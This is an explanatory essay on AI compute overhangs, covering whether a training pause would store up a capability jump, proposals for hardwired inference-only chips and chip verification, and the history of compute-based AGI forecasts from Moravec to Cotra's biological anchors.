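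Companies have also begun to buy separate hardware for generating text. Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 for the inference unit of Groq, whose chips keep a model's weights in very fast memory on the chip. AI Central's *Cerebras* (2026) describes OpenAI's $10 billion bet on Cerebras, another such supplier, with 750 megawatts of equipment to be installed by 2028. If this continues, the size of a training cluster will be a poorer guide to how many copies of a model its owner can run.

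### Is there any slack in 2026?

Purchases on that scale suggest that few AI chips sat idle in 2026, but a hardware overhang can also come from busy chips that their owners can divert to a new system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a leading company devotes 50 per cent of its compute to research into stronger models, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. When a training run ends, the company could use the compute reserved for research into stronger models to run copies of the new model instead. This would postpone its next experiments and training run, so the company would do it only if the copies were worth more.

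Steady use of the chips also makes the change less sudden. When a better model comes out, it runs on chips that an older model was using, so the number of copies may hardly change even though each one is more capable. Shulman and Sandberg's late breakthrough would instead run on computers that had never run anything like it. Today, the number of copies would jump suddenly only if a model were so good that its owner moved most other work off the chips, or if a new method ran the same model with much less compute.

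### Would a pause store up a jump?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI used the overhang argument in favour of developing AI sooner. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI wrote that many of its people thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would probably mean "less of a compute overhang".

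The same reasoning counts against a pause. If training stops while chip makers carry on, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. How much larger depends on whether chips only get cheaper or companies also keep buying more of them. Gan assumes both happen, with total compute doubling every six months.

| Length of pause | Growth from cheaper chips alone (1.3 times a year) | Growth if total compute doubles every six months |
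|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | 3.7 times | 1,024 times |

Developers might not use all of this growth to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose research runs twice as fast with four times the compute. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Gan's equations imply that if it waited a year and then gave research its usual half of the compute, it would need 11 months, and would finish about five months late instead of twelve. But it could also take the original 18 months, using an eighth of its compute and leaving the rest for safety research and customers. In this model, stockpiled compute causes a jump in AI capabilities only if the rules after the pause allow one.

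A stockpile can also make cheating easier while the pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two countries that both pause when one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because compute would have kept growing. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. If monitoring is half as expensive, this happens after 31.8 months. These dates depend on assumed costs and on the AI Futures Project's judgements about how fast AI will improve, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict when it would occur.

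The first reply to the overhang argument is that chip supply responds to demand. Companies barred from training new models would have less reason to order hardware, so a pause would slow the growth of the stockpile. But they would still want chips to serve customers. The simplest pause in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would require companies to use all their compute for inference, which could keep orders high. Companies that expected the pause to end might also stock up in advance. Demand can also come from outside AI, as when video games paid for the development of the GPUs that trained AlexNet.

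Another reply is that developers would have more chips after a pause but would not know how to use them well, because methods need experiments and nobody would have run any at the new scale. OpenAI's early rule for dividing compute between weights and text did little harm in small runs but wasted a lot of compute in large ones. Sandberg's point about sequence also applies, since researchers cannot learn the result of an experiment before running it, however many chips they have. This reply is weaker if small experiments continue during the pause, because the Transformer and many other improvements took little compute to develop.

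AI Impacts looked for examples of such an overhang in other technologies and concluded that there were none. A reader objected that most technologies wait for research into the technology itself, while AI may be waiting for compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. The history of neural networks partly supports the objection. Many researchers turned away from them for years while hardware improved, and AlexNet then won by a wide margin. But hardware explains only part of that margin, since AlexNet also needed new data and training methods.

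Governments could reduce the jump by lifting a pause in steps, raising the limit on training runs slightly each time. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that people who see a jump coming may prefer to keep extending the pause, or to lift it very slowly. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) raises the opposite danger, that many developers will gather just below the limit and race as soon as it rises.

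The AI Futures Project proposes a more drastic remedy in Plan A, its plan for an agreement between the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the agreement broke down, each country would be able to destroy the chips the other had installed since the deal. It could use remote kill switches, or the chips could be kept in a third country, such as Mongolia for American data centres. A stockpile would then be useful only while the agreement held.

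### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed a way to keep the stockpile from growing. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus (2026). The United States and China would agree, for perhaps ten years, not to make chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. The older chips would remain under inspection until inference-only chips could replace them.

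Training changes a model's weights, so the simplest way to prevent training is to make the weights permanent. AI Central's *Hardwired* (2026) describes an existing chip that does this, the HC1, made by the Toronto company Taalas with the eight billion weights of one of Meta's Llama models etched into the silicon. Taalas reports 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200. A small area of ordinary memory holds the text being processed and optional adjustments to the model, so users can still adapt it a little. Few customers want a chip tied to one model while better models come out every few months, but a pause would remove that drawback.

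Existing chips need another kind of restriction. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. A group running 5,000 copies of a model, each at 50 tokens a second, sends out about 1 MB a second. At that rate, sending one full set of changes to GPT-3's weights, about 350 GB, would take four days, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. Methods for training over slow links could weaken this protection, and Scher and Thiergart count them among the main difficulties.

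The supply chain makes the plan more realistic than it may sound. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. The hardwired pause would still need a thorough census of existing hardware. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that hides a $10 million purchase loses a large deduction.

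In Mint (2026), Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to hide. The table shows how many of the same chips would be enough to repeat that training in the same time as efficiency improves, at three published rates.

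| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (the September 2026 experiment with public models) | 10,500 | 1,100 |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 410 | 2 |
| 6 times (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) | 13 | fewer than 1 |

At the lowest rate, inspectors would still be looking for a sizeable data centre after ten years, while at the higher rates they would eventually be looking for a single computer. Repeating Astra is easier than advancing well beyond it, which Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. But if advancing that far took ten times as much compute as Astra, a threefold gain each year would close that gap in about two years. A ten-year pause therefore works only if progress slows a great deal, either because researchers lack chips for experiments or because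 governments restrict the research as well.

Restricting research is harder than restricting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a country could develop methods on a small secret cluster and then use them in permitted training on its large, inspected clusters. Running models for research also takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to monitor nearly all chips.

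The hardwired pause would prevent most stockpiling of hardware for training, but it could increase the hardware overhang for running AI. Ten years of production would leave a huge number of inference chips. Those with etched weights could run only the old models. Programmable ones could run a new model as soon as somebody trained it, unless they were restricted to approved models, an option Holliday suggests.

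### What scale-dependence means for limits

The rates in the table come from years when training compute was growing or from a small-scale experiment, and efficiency might improve at a different rate under a limit. In August 2026, Forethought drew two conclusions about this from the evidence that the largest gains appear only at large scale.

First, a cap on the size of training runs should remain effective for longer than people had thought. One proposed treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters expected the compute needed for a given ability to fall by a factor of three every year, so they also wanted to ban research into better algorithms, which they admitted is normally a bad idea. Forethought compares two projections based on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. In one, compute grows and efficiency improves 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every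 7 months. In the other, compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP and efficiency improves only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

If a dangerous model takes ten times as much compute as the cap allows, efficiency gains would close that gap in about 1.9 years at the faster rate and 3.6 years at the slower one. Future gains may fall short of even the slower rate, because most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which can't be done again. Governments have less reason to police research if progress does slow in this way.

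Forethought also concludes that it would be very hard to hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing. In Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows down. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. If somebody then built a very bad one, it might be only 100 times more efficient than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but they could hardly fail to notice. Delay also makes such a method more valuable, so finding it later could produce a large efficiency overhang.

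This is persuasive for methods like the Transformer, but nobody knows how many more there are. Plan A would also confine training to inspected clusters, which would limit how many people could stumble on such a method. But it would make research transparent, so one laboratory's discovery would soon reach the others.

Better training text is a partial exception to the argument about caps. In the September 2026 experiment, it saved more compute than better model recipes did, in runs far smaller than the proposed limit. At the combined rate of 1.57 times a year, a tenfold gap would take about five years to close, even longer than Forethought estimates, but the experiment left out some kinds of text that leading companies use heavily. Under a cap on training, developers could also still use existing large models to select or write text for smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI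 Research* therefore includes inspecting training data among its possible measures.

Post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, is a bigger problem because it can greatly improve a model's ability, as it did for OpenAI's o3. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works well only in large models. If so, a strict cap would also limit how much it can add. But the evidence that it needs large models is inconclusive, and a cap set near today's largest runs would still allow models that are large enough.

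Some gains need no further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level ability if they reason at length, make repeated attempts or work as agents. A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50, and one success is enough if a program can check the answers. A limit on training compute would not apply to those attempts, and under a hardwired pause, inference-only chips would make them cheaper.

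## Can hardware trends predict when a method will become practical?

Anyone who designs a long pause needs to forecast what a given amount of compute will achieve years later. People have made such forecasts for AI since the 1970s, mostly with the same recipe:

1. Estimate how much compute the task needs.
2. Estimate how fast the compute that somebody can afford is growing.
3. Convert the shortfall into years and read off the date.

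The first step assumes that forecasters can know the requirement before anyone has a working method. The second assumes that the trend will continue and that somebody will spend the money on this task. The third assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is, an assumption that Shulman and Sandberg doubted.

Charney could safely make these assumptions in 1950 because he had a working weather program and a faster computer was on the way. Nobody had a program for human-level AI, so forecasters based their estimates on the brain instead.

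### Moravec's forecasts

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made one of the first such forecasts as a student at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he compared the brain with the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. The eye takes in about ten images a second, and he assumed the brain performs a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, on each whole image, or 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. A second estimate, based on how fast 40 billion neurons can switch on and off, gave a similar gap, and he settled on a factor of a million.

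A computer slightly weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate the remaining thousandfold drop would take 15 years. Moravec expected the microprocessor boom to shorten this to ten years, or 1986.

His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with "a billion times the present processing power". He also thought that existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well.

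In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) bases his later estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimates that the retina detects a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) in total. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, to match it.

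Scaling by size was debatable. The essay gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would have given an answer 100 times lower. Moravec preferred size because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

He listed his changing forecasts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

| Date of forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
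|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A project like the Apollo moon programme, costing billions | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories make | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The requirement rose 100-fold, while the budget fell by a factor of more than a million, from a few billion dollars to $1,000. The date therefore moved mainly because Moravec changed his mind about what anyone would pay. Others used the same method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in about 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

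Moravec's last hardware forecast looks roughly right. Each of the gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 had a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If price-performance grows 1.3 times a year, a card at the same price will reach 100 trillion around 2028. (A graphics chip's operations are only loosely comparable with Moravec's instructions.)

Moravec was wrong about spending. In a 1998 essay, he argued that AI would have to wait for affordable machines because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when real humans cost so much less. Companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run because they can sell the result to millions of users. Moravec saw that this was possible, since his essay describes training a program on a large factory computer and copying it into many robots. But he imagined a factory computer with perhaps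 1,000 times the power of a robot's. If the 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 Astra are as fast as GB300s, together they have 2.5 million times the computing power he estimated for a human brain.

He also got the order of progress wrong. He expected theorem proving to be one of the easier skills for computers and social interaction one of the hardest, but language models could hold a fluent conversation well before they could prove difficult theorems.

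### Thirty years at one MIPS

If AI depended on computers as powerful as the brain, weak computers could explain why it had disappointed people. Moravec claimed in 1998 that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while those running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding shrank while the number of research groups grew, so as prices fell, the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A PDP-10 cost about a million dollars in the 1970s, and a workstation of similar speed cost $10,000 in the mid-1980s.

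The claim is oversimplified. Moravec credits the IBM 704, a 1950s mainframe, with "a good fraction of a MIPS", but the later IBM 7090 did only about 100,000 operations a second. In his 1976 essay, he also estimates that sharing a PDP-10 left each user with a tenth of its power, while the owner of a workstation had the whole machine. The power available to one researcher therefore probably grew at least tenfold. That is far less than 100,000-fold, so he was broadly right about ordinary laboratories.

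Some groups had much more computing power. Moravec lists chess, oil exploration and intelligence work as exceptions, and Witbrock and Zagha used IBM's GF11 supercomputer.

It is harder to show that weak computers caused the slow progress. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available. If it depends on the typical one, he pointed out, a few researchers with supercomputers should achieve more than a crowd with workstations, and it would make sense to employ only those few. Chess programmers had access to the largest machines and their programs improved steadily for 40 years, which fits Moravec's view. But they also had a search method that kept producing better results as computers got faster, which researchers in other areas of AI often lacked.

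### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind. In 2020 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one, in a draft report of more than 200 pages. She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI summarises her six estimates, or anchors, of what this would take with the methods of 2020:

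| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
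| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The *horizon* is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a program that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

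Estimates from the lifetime anchor depend heavily on judgement. Moravec's figure for the brain gives 10²³ operations over 32 years, a third of what GPT-3 took to train. Cotra's median is 100,000 times higher, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She estimated from comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, that the AI of the time was about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence about the AI methods of 2020.

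For the second step of the recipe, Cotra assumed three trends:

- The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- After a rapid rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

If we use 2.5 years for the algorithms, these rates combine to increase *effective compute*, the amount of compute adjusted for better methods, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 78 per cent chance before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

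In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could then develop the rest. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed. Chinchilla scaling pushed her forecast in the other direction. It made training more efficient, but it also showed that a network of a given size should learn from more text. Because her method took the size of the network from the brain, the compute requirement went up.

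By 2026 Ajeya Cotra was tracking what AI could do instead of comparing it with brains. In January she predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. She gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years. She expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*.

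### Which inputs were wrong?

The main retrospective is Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's to include AI that speeds up its own development. Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, in which effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth from more compute with 3-fold growth from better algorithms.

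According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's estimates of prices and spending were close, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer, and her big mistake was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't aim directly at a target nobody has reached.

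Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is roughly 10¹¹ times higher.

| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5 times | 28 | 2048 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 3 times a year | 5.6 times | 15 | 2035 |
| Epoch AI's measurements | 10.7 times | 11 | 2031 |

This leaves out the rapid rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, but the dates are close to those of the full models. Crox's update of Davidson's model gave 2030.

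However, Astral Codex Ten is too confident about the size of Cotra's mistake. The threefold rate is disputed, and the experiment with public models published in September 2026 found a rate of only 1.57 times a year. If that is right, Cotra's rate of about 1.3 was not far off. Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute, so a forecaster who multiplies the two trends can't assume that the algorithmic trend would continue if compute stopped growing.

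The disagreement also affects estimates of how far AI has come on Cotra's scale. Training Astra took roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2020, the same result would have taken 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is past the lifetime anchor but only 1/200 of the short-horizon anchor. If they improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, it would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP, which is right at the lifetime anchor.

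On either estimate of progress, no training run has yet used enough compute to test the short-horizon anchor. Astral Codex Ten considers the anchor already refuted, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. But this confuses task length with Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before a change in training shows its effect. A model can learn from predicting one word at a time and still complete a job that takes hours.

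Cotra was more successful at choosing the method, since she assumed that training ever larger neural networks would keep working, and it did. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a new method would make her calculation irrelevant, and that people would look for one if the existing method was going to take until the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such shift has happened, though Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner. Reasoning models are the best candidate for a shift, but they still start from the large networks Cotra had in mind.

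### When the requirement is unknown

McCarthy's objection applies to every version of the recipe. The compute a task needs depends on the method, and nobody knows the best method in advance. Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. To search as fast as Deep Blue, an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But Deep Blue's speed showed only how much compute its own program needed. In Hippke's test, Stockfish played at Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, about 44,000 times less than the 3 million for Deep Blue.

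More compute can also fail to help, as when plain play-outs in Go kept overrating bad moves even as more were run. The recipe therefore gives neither a firm earliest date nor a firm latest one. Cotra called her result a "soft upper bound" because training one huge model is a brute-force approach, and researchers might first find one that needs less compute. The bound still assumes that the brute-force approach would work.

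The usual reply is that exponential growth turns a huge uncertainty about compute into a modest one about time. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³. Growth of 10.7 times a year covers that range in less than 13 years, so even an absurdly high requirement would delay the date only to the late 2030s. Astral Codex Ten adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. This cancellation protects the average against one bad anchor, but not against an error the anchors share, such as a wrong figure for how efficient AI is compared with the brain.

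The reply holds only while growth stays fast, and much of that growth came from increased spending. If the cost of the largest training run kept rising 3.5 times a year from Astra's $500 million or more, it would exceed $400 trillion by 2037, several times the world's yearly economic output. With a fixed budget, effective compute would grow only through cheaper chips and better algorithms. If chips improved 1.3 times a year and algorithms 1.57 to 3 times, crossing the same range of anchors would take 22 to 42 years.
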